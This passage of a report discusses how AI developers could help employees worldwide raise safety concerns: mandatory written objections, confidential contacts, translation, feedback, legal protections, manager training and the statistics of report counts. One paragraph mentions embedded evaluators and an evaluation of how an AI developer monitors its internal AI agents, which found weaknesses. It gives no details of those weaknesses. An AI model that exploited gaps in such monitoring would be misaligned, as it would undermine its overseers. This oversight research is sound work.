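Second, these systems work worst for the people whose jobs most resemble hers. Maintenance staff send only 3.3 per cent of reports in the United States, 5 per cent in Britain and 9 per cent in Japan, and people who build aircraft send hardly any. NASA rarely hears from Boeing employees, although an American expert panel criticised the company's safety culture in 2024. According to Australia's system, maintenance staff may report less because they work in close, stable teams, whereas flight crews change from trip to trip. In Britain, people who file reports often ask that their managers not be told, because they fear losing their jobs.

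### Making objections part of the job

An employer could require people to object, so that objecting would no longer look like defiance. At a meeting about releasing a model, the most junior person could speak first. Before the meeting, the employer could have everyone who worked on the safety tests submit the strongest reason they know of not to release it. The engineer would then mention the unfinished test because she had been asked for problems, without having to decide whether she was entitled to raise one.

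An invented example shows why the order might matter. Four junior engineers attend a release meeting, and each has a 30 per cent chance of having noticed a certain problem. An engineer who has noticed it mentions it 80 per cent of the time if no senior person has spoken, but only 40 per cent of the time after the head of research has called the model ready. The chance that at least one of them mentions it is:

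- Juniors first: 1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.8)^4 ≈ 67 per cent
- Juniors last: 1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.4)^4 ≈ 40 per cent

How much it helps to have the boss speak last depends on how much a boss's opinion silences people, which nobody has measured at an AI developer. Speaking order also doesn't help an engineer in Bengaluru who is asleep during a meeting in California, so written objections seem more useful for a company with offices around the world.

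Evidence from aviation is mixed on whether a duty to speak up works. The first officer of Korean Air 801 had a duty to challenge the captain's errors and did not. Denmark's duty to report came with immunity, and there was a good chance that somebody else would report the same event, so it was in people's interest to comply. An AI developer could imitate this by asking several people separately about each test.

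Requiring everyone to write an objection would take little staff time, about ten hours per release if 20 people each spent half an hour. The bigger problem is that the head of safety may not be able to tell which engineers are worried and which are only filling in the form. Also asking each person whether they would delay the release would help, though it would bring back some of the pressure to agree. Managers might use the forms to shift blame after an accident by arguing that everyone had a chance to object. Company lawyers may also dislike a written record of objections that a court could later demand.

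### A person to talk to, as well as a form

An anonymous form hides the reporter's name from everyone, including the person who has to investigate. Most aviation systems are confidential instead, so the person receiving the report can know who sent it but keeps the name secret. An investigator can then call back and ask which test stopped and where the logs are. GAIN Working Group E warns that further investigation may be impossible if reporters hide their identity or refuse an interview. NAVEX's hotline data show a similar problem, as most anonymous reporters never return to the system after filing.

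A named contact outside the engineer's reporting line could also help her work out whether there is a problem. Many insiders in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey doubted that they could judge a risk, and a web form does not help with that. The contact would need to understand safety testing and have the authority to ask for documents, so the job would suit a senior engineer more than an HR manager. Employing such a person is expensive, particularly if each region has its own contact.

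Many employees will not trust a contact paid by the company, so the anonymous form should remain. Neither route can hide someone whose report could only have come from a few people. As Yang points out, details that are harmless separately can identify a reporter when combined. If four people ran the unfinished test, removing the engineer's name from her report protects her very little. The contact could instead ask for the logs of every test for the release and find the problem without mentioning any report.

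An outsider could also be the named contact. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, with a route to the board for serious concerns. In March 2026 an employee of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators.

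The proposal is for inspecting safeguards, not for receiving complaints, but staff could easily mention a problem to an evaluator who interviews them. If the evaluator interviewed everyone who worked on a test, it would also be harder to guess who had raised the problem. The drawback is that these evaluations are small. METR sent one person to Anthropic, and its work at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, lasted six days. An evaluator based in California might never speak to anyone in Bengaluru.

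### Reports in the reporter's own language

Ng and colleagues found that employees who were more confident in their English spoke up more, so letting people report in any language should help some staff. It would probably help contractors and operations staff more than researchers. The evidence is correlational, and the study did not test translation.

Translation costs less than it used to, but letting staff report in their own language can help identify them. If a London office has three Korean speakers, a report in Korean narrows the search to those three. The system should translate each report before anyone who knows the staff reads it, and keep the original where managers cannot see it.

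A human translator would be one more person who knows what was reported, so an AI developer would be tempted to use its own model. Delegates at the meeting Yang attended discussed similar uses of AI. They thought that software handling reports should run on the organisation's own servers, and warned that it might miss irony or subtle expressions. The system most needs to preserve subtle warnings, since translation could easily turn a careful "it may be worth checking the number of runs" into a casual suggestion. An AI developer also has to consider which of the reporter's colleagues can read what passes through its models.

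### Answers that people can see

The 33-country survey by Knoll and colleagues suggests that many employees keep quiet because they expect nothing to happen. If so, the company should show them what happened to earlier concerns. Danish air traffic control tells each reporter when it receives a report and again when it finishes the analysis. Controllers also discuss reported events in group briefings twice a year and receive a safety letter four times a year. GAIN Working Group E concluded from this experience that without useful feedback, staff would come to see reporting as mere paperwork.

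The American system receives more reports than any other without telling reporters what came of them, which is evidence that personal replies aren't necessary. Instead, NASA publishes selected reports in a monthly newsletter and issues warnings. In one case, a single engineer reported that following an aircraft manual's instructions for fitting a part could disable an engine's braking system, and the resulting warning led the manufacturer to correct the manual. But American pilots are also protected from penalties when they report. An AI engineer who reports a colleague's unfinished test gets no such benefit, so a reply may matter more to her.

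A developer could publish an internal list of concerns, each with the decision, the reason and the date. For the engineer's report, the entry might be: "The test stopped early. We have rerun it and delayed the release by two days." The main drawback is the time needed to write honest reasons.

A published list of concerns may also expose the people who raised them, especially in small offices. Leaving out the office and waiting a month before publishing would reduce the risk, but an answer that comes after the release is less persuasive. A long series of polite rejections, even with reasons, may also discourage staff from reporting. But hiding the rejections would mislead staff, and they would probably find out anyway.

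### The strictest law, everywhere

A company could remove most of the legal gap between the engineer in Bengaluru and a colleague in London by promising every employee the most protective terms that apply anywhere it operates. No single law is the strictest on every point, so the promise would have to combine several:

- From Britain, protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, whatever the employee's job.
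- From Japan, a presumption that a dismissal or disciplinary action within a year of a report is retaliation.
- From the EU, an acknowledgement within seven days.
- From California, monthly updates on what the company is doing.

The Danish and Dutch figures suggest that protection affects how many people report. The figures concern punishment by the state, though, and a company cannot promise immunity from prosecution. It can promise not to dismiss, demote or sue people for reporting, and not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake that they report within, for example, 72 hours.

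If a developer promised more protection than local law requires, it would take longer to dismiss people who have reported something, including some who reported to protect their jobs. Denmark handles a similar problem by letting employers retrain air traffic controllers or remove them from duty for incompetence, but not as a punishment. A developer could likewise let managers act on poor performance if they first show the evidence to someone outside the employee's management chain.

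A promise not to retaliate is weak without a court to enforce it. Most large companies already ban retaliation, yet in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's survey, most Indian employees who had reported misconduct perceived retaliation. To make the promise enforceable, the company would have to put it in the employment contract with the Indian subsidiary and agree to binding arbitration. Even that would not help much against a slightly worse performance review, so the company would also need to compare the pay and ratings of people who had reported with those of similar colleagues.

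### Teaching managers to listen

*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports a controlled trial of whether a company can get managers to make their teams feel safer. At the pharmaceutical company Sandoz/Novartis, the researchers randomly divided about 1,000 teams in more than 65 countries into three groups for six weeks. Managers in one group received emails and a one-page guide encouraging them to hold weekly one-to-one meetings about what mattered to each employee personally. Managers in the second group received similar encouragement, but their guide told them to ask what was getting in the way of people's work. Managers in the third group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

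Psychological safety, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose 1.8 points more in the first group than in the third (0.16 standard deviations; 95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 3.3 points). The effect was larger (4.4 points) among the one-third of teams that started with the least psychological safety. Asking about obstacles at work, which is closer to inviting people to raise problems, had a smaller average effect (0.8 points) that was not statistically significant, though it did seem to help teams that started in the middle (3.0 points). Managers who want to hear about problems may therefore need to show some interest in the person first.

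The trial detected no change in whether employees felt free to speak their minds in the company as a whole without fear of negative consequences. A better relationship with her manager might help the engineer tell him about the unfinished test, but if he dismissed her concern, it might not help her write to the head of safety.

The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most research on voice, but only about half of the teams had enough survey answers to include in the main analysis. The researchers measured how safe people felt soon after the six weeks ended, not whether anyone raised more concerns or whether the effect lasted. In an updated version, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2025) found that the meetings worked particularly well for junior leaders and for mostly male teams.

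An AI developer could repeat the trial cheaply, since the emails cost almost nothing and the meetings take some of managers' time. It could also add a module on recognising indirect warnings, which might matter more for managers whose staff are on another continent. The strongest objection is that better listening cannot help when a manager has heard the concern and decided to release the model anyway.

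### What silence from an office means

A company that opens these routes will want to know whether staff in each country use them. The number of reports from an office is a very weak measure of this when the office is small.

According to NAVEX, the typical company based in Asia-Pacific logs 0.83 reports per 100 employees a year. An office of 300 people with that rate would expect 0.83 × 3 ≈ 2.5 reports. If people report independently of one another, the chance of receiving none in a year is e^−2.5, where e is about 2.718. The same calculation for other offices gives:

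| Staff | Expected reports in a year | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 300 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 0.02% |

A normal office of 100 people therefore has an almost even chance of reporting nothing all year. The actual chance is probably higher, partly because NAVEX's medians are too high and partly because one incident can produce several reports, which leaves more years with none for the same average.

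Comparing yearly report counts between offices is just as unreliable. If staff in one 300-person office report half as often as staff in another of the same size, the first office will still log at least as many reports as the second in about 35% of years.

The benchmark also covers every kind of complaint. If 0.69 per cent of reports concern the quality or safety of a product, as in NAVEX's data, the 300-person office would receive one such report every 58 years on average. AI developers do much more safety work than most companies, but even if safety reports were 20 times as common, the office would receive none in about seven years out of ten.

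Written objections would give the company more data for comparing offices. If ten people in Bengaluru completed a form for each of 12 releases a year, the company would have 120 answers from that office instead of two or three reports. It could also send a harmless test concern through the channel in each office and time the response, which would measure responsiveness without waiting for a real report.

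### One system or local versions?

Some researchers would adapt reporting systems to each country. Noort and colleagues and Peksatici both recommend adapting crew resource management training in this way. Huang and colleagues found that formal schemes did less in hierarchical countries unless staff felt that dissent was welcome. South Korean students strongly preferred anonymous reporting. Both findings support adapting systems by country. GAIN Working Group E also says that no single method will suit everyone, and recommends asking future users what they need.

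The main argument against adapting the system to each country is that country averages describe individuals badly, even in their preferences for anonymous reporting. A company that offered only an anonymous form in Seoul would fail the many staff there who would rather talk to someone. It would also have to decide which version applied to a Korean engineer in California.

Adapting a reporting system to different cultures can also teach managers stereotypes. A manager who learns that Indian staff are deferential may assume that an Indian engineer's silence about a test is cultural and not ask her whether something is wrong with it. If she does object, he may treat it as a bigger confrontation than she intended. She could also reasonably conclude that the company sees her as the problem if it sends her, but not her American colleagues, on an assertiveness course. The course wouldn't help if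 she had kept quiet because of her visa or a bad boss.

But a single system is not culturally neutral. At most leading AI developers, its designer probably works in California and may assume that people write in English, put objections bluntly and trust a hotline run by an American company. Merritt and Maurino made a similar complaint about aviation.

Aviation shares principles across countries and lets the details vary. European law extended mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting to the rest of the EU in the 2000s. ICAO's *Experience on Aviation Safety Reporting and Intelligence* gives a figure of more than 350,000 European reports in 2024, with a steady rate of over 30 per 1,000 airport movements. Common rules can evidently produce many reports across a mixed group of countries, although an overall rate can hide a country where few people report. Japan also has a compulsory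 system, but added a voluntary one for less serious events. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the voluntary system started in July 2014 and treats the source of each report as confidential. Yang reports that 98 per cent of the voluntary reports arrive through member organisations, such as airlines, and only 2 per cent directly from individuals.

An AI developer could similarly keep the protections, the deadlines and the right to bypass a manager the same in every office. Each office could choose its own named contact, examples and training based on what its staff say, rather than on a country's power distance score. Offering every reporting route in every office costs more than choosing one per country, but the developer does not have to guess which route Koreans or Indians prefer.

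Offices would struggle to tell from report counts whether their local choices worked. If a change doubled reports in a 300-person office from 2.5 to 5 a year, the company would need about nine years of counts before the change and nine after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The company would have to ask staff directly or try the same change in many offices at once.
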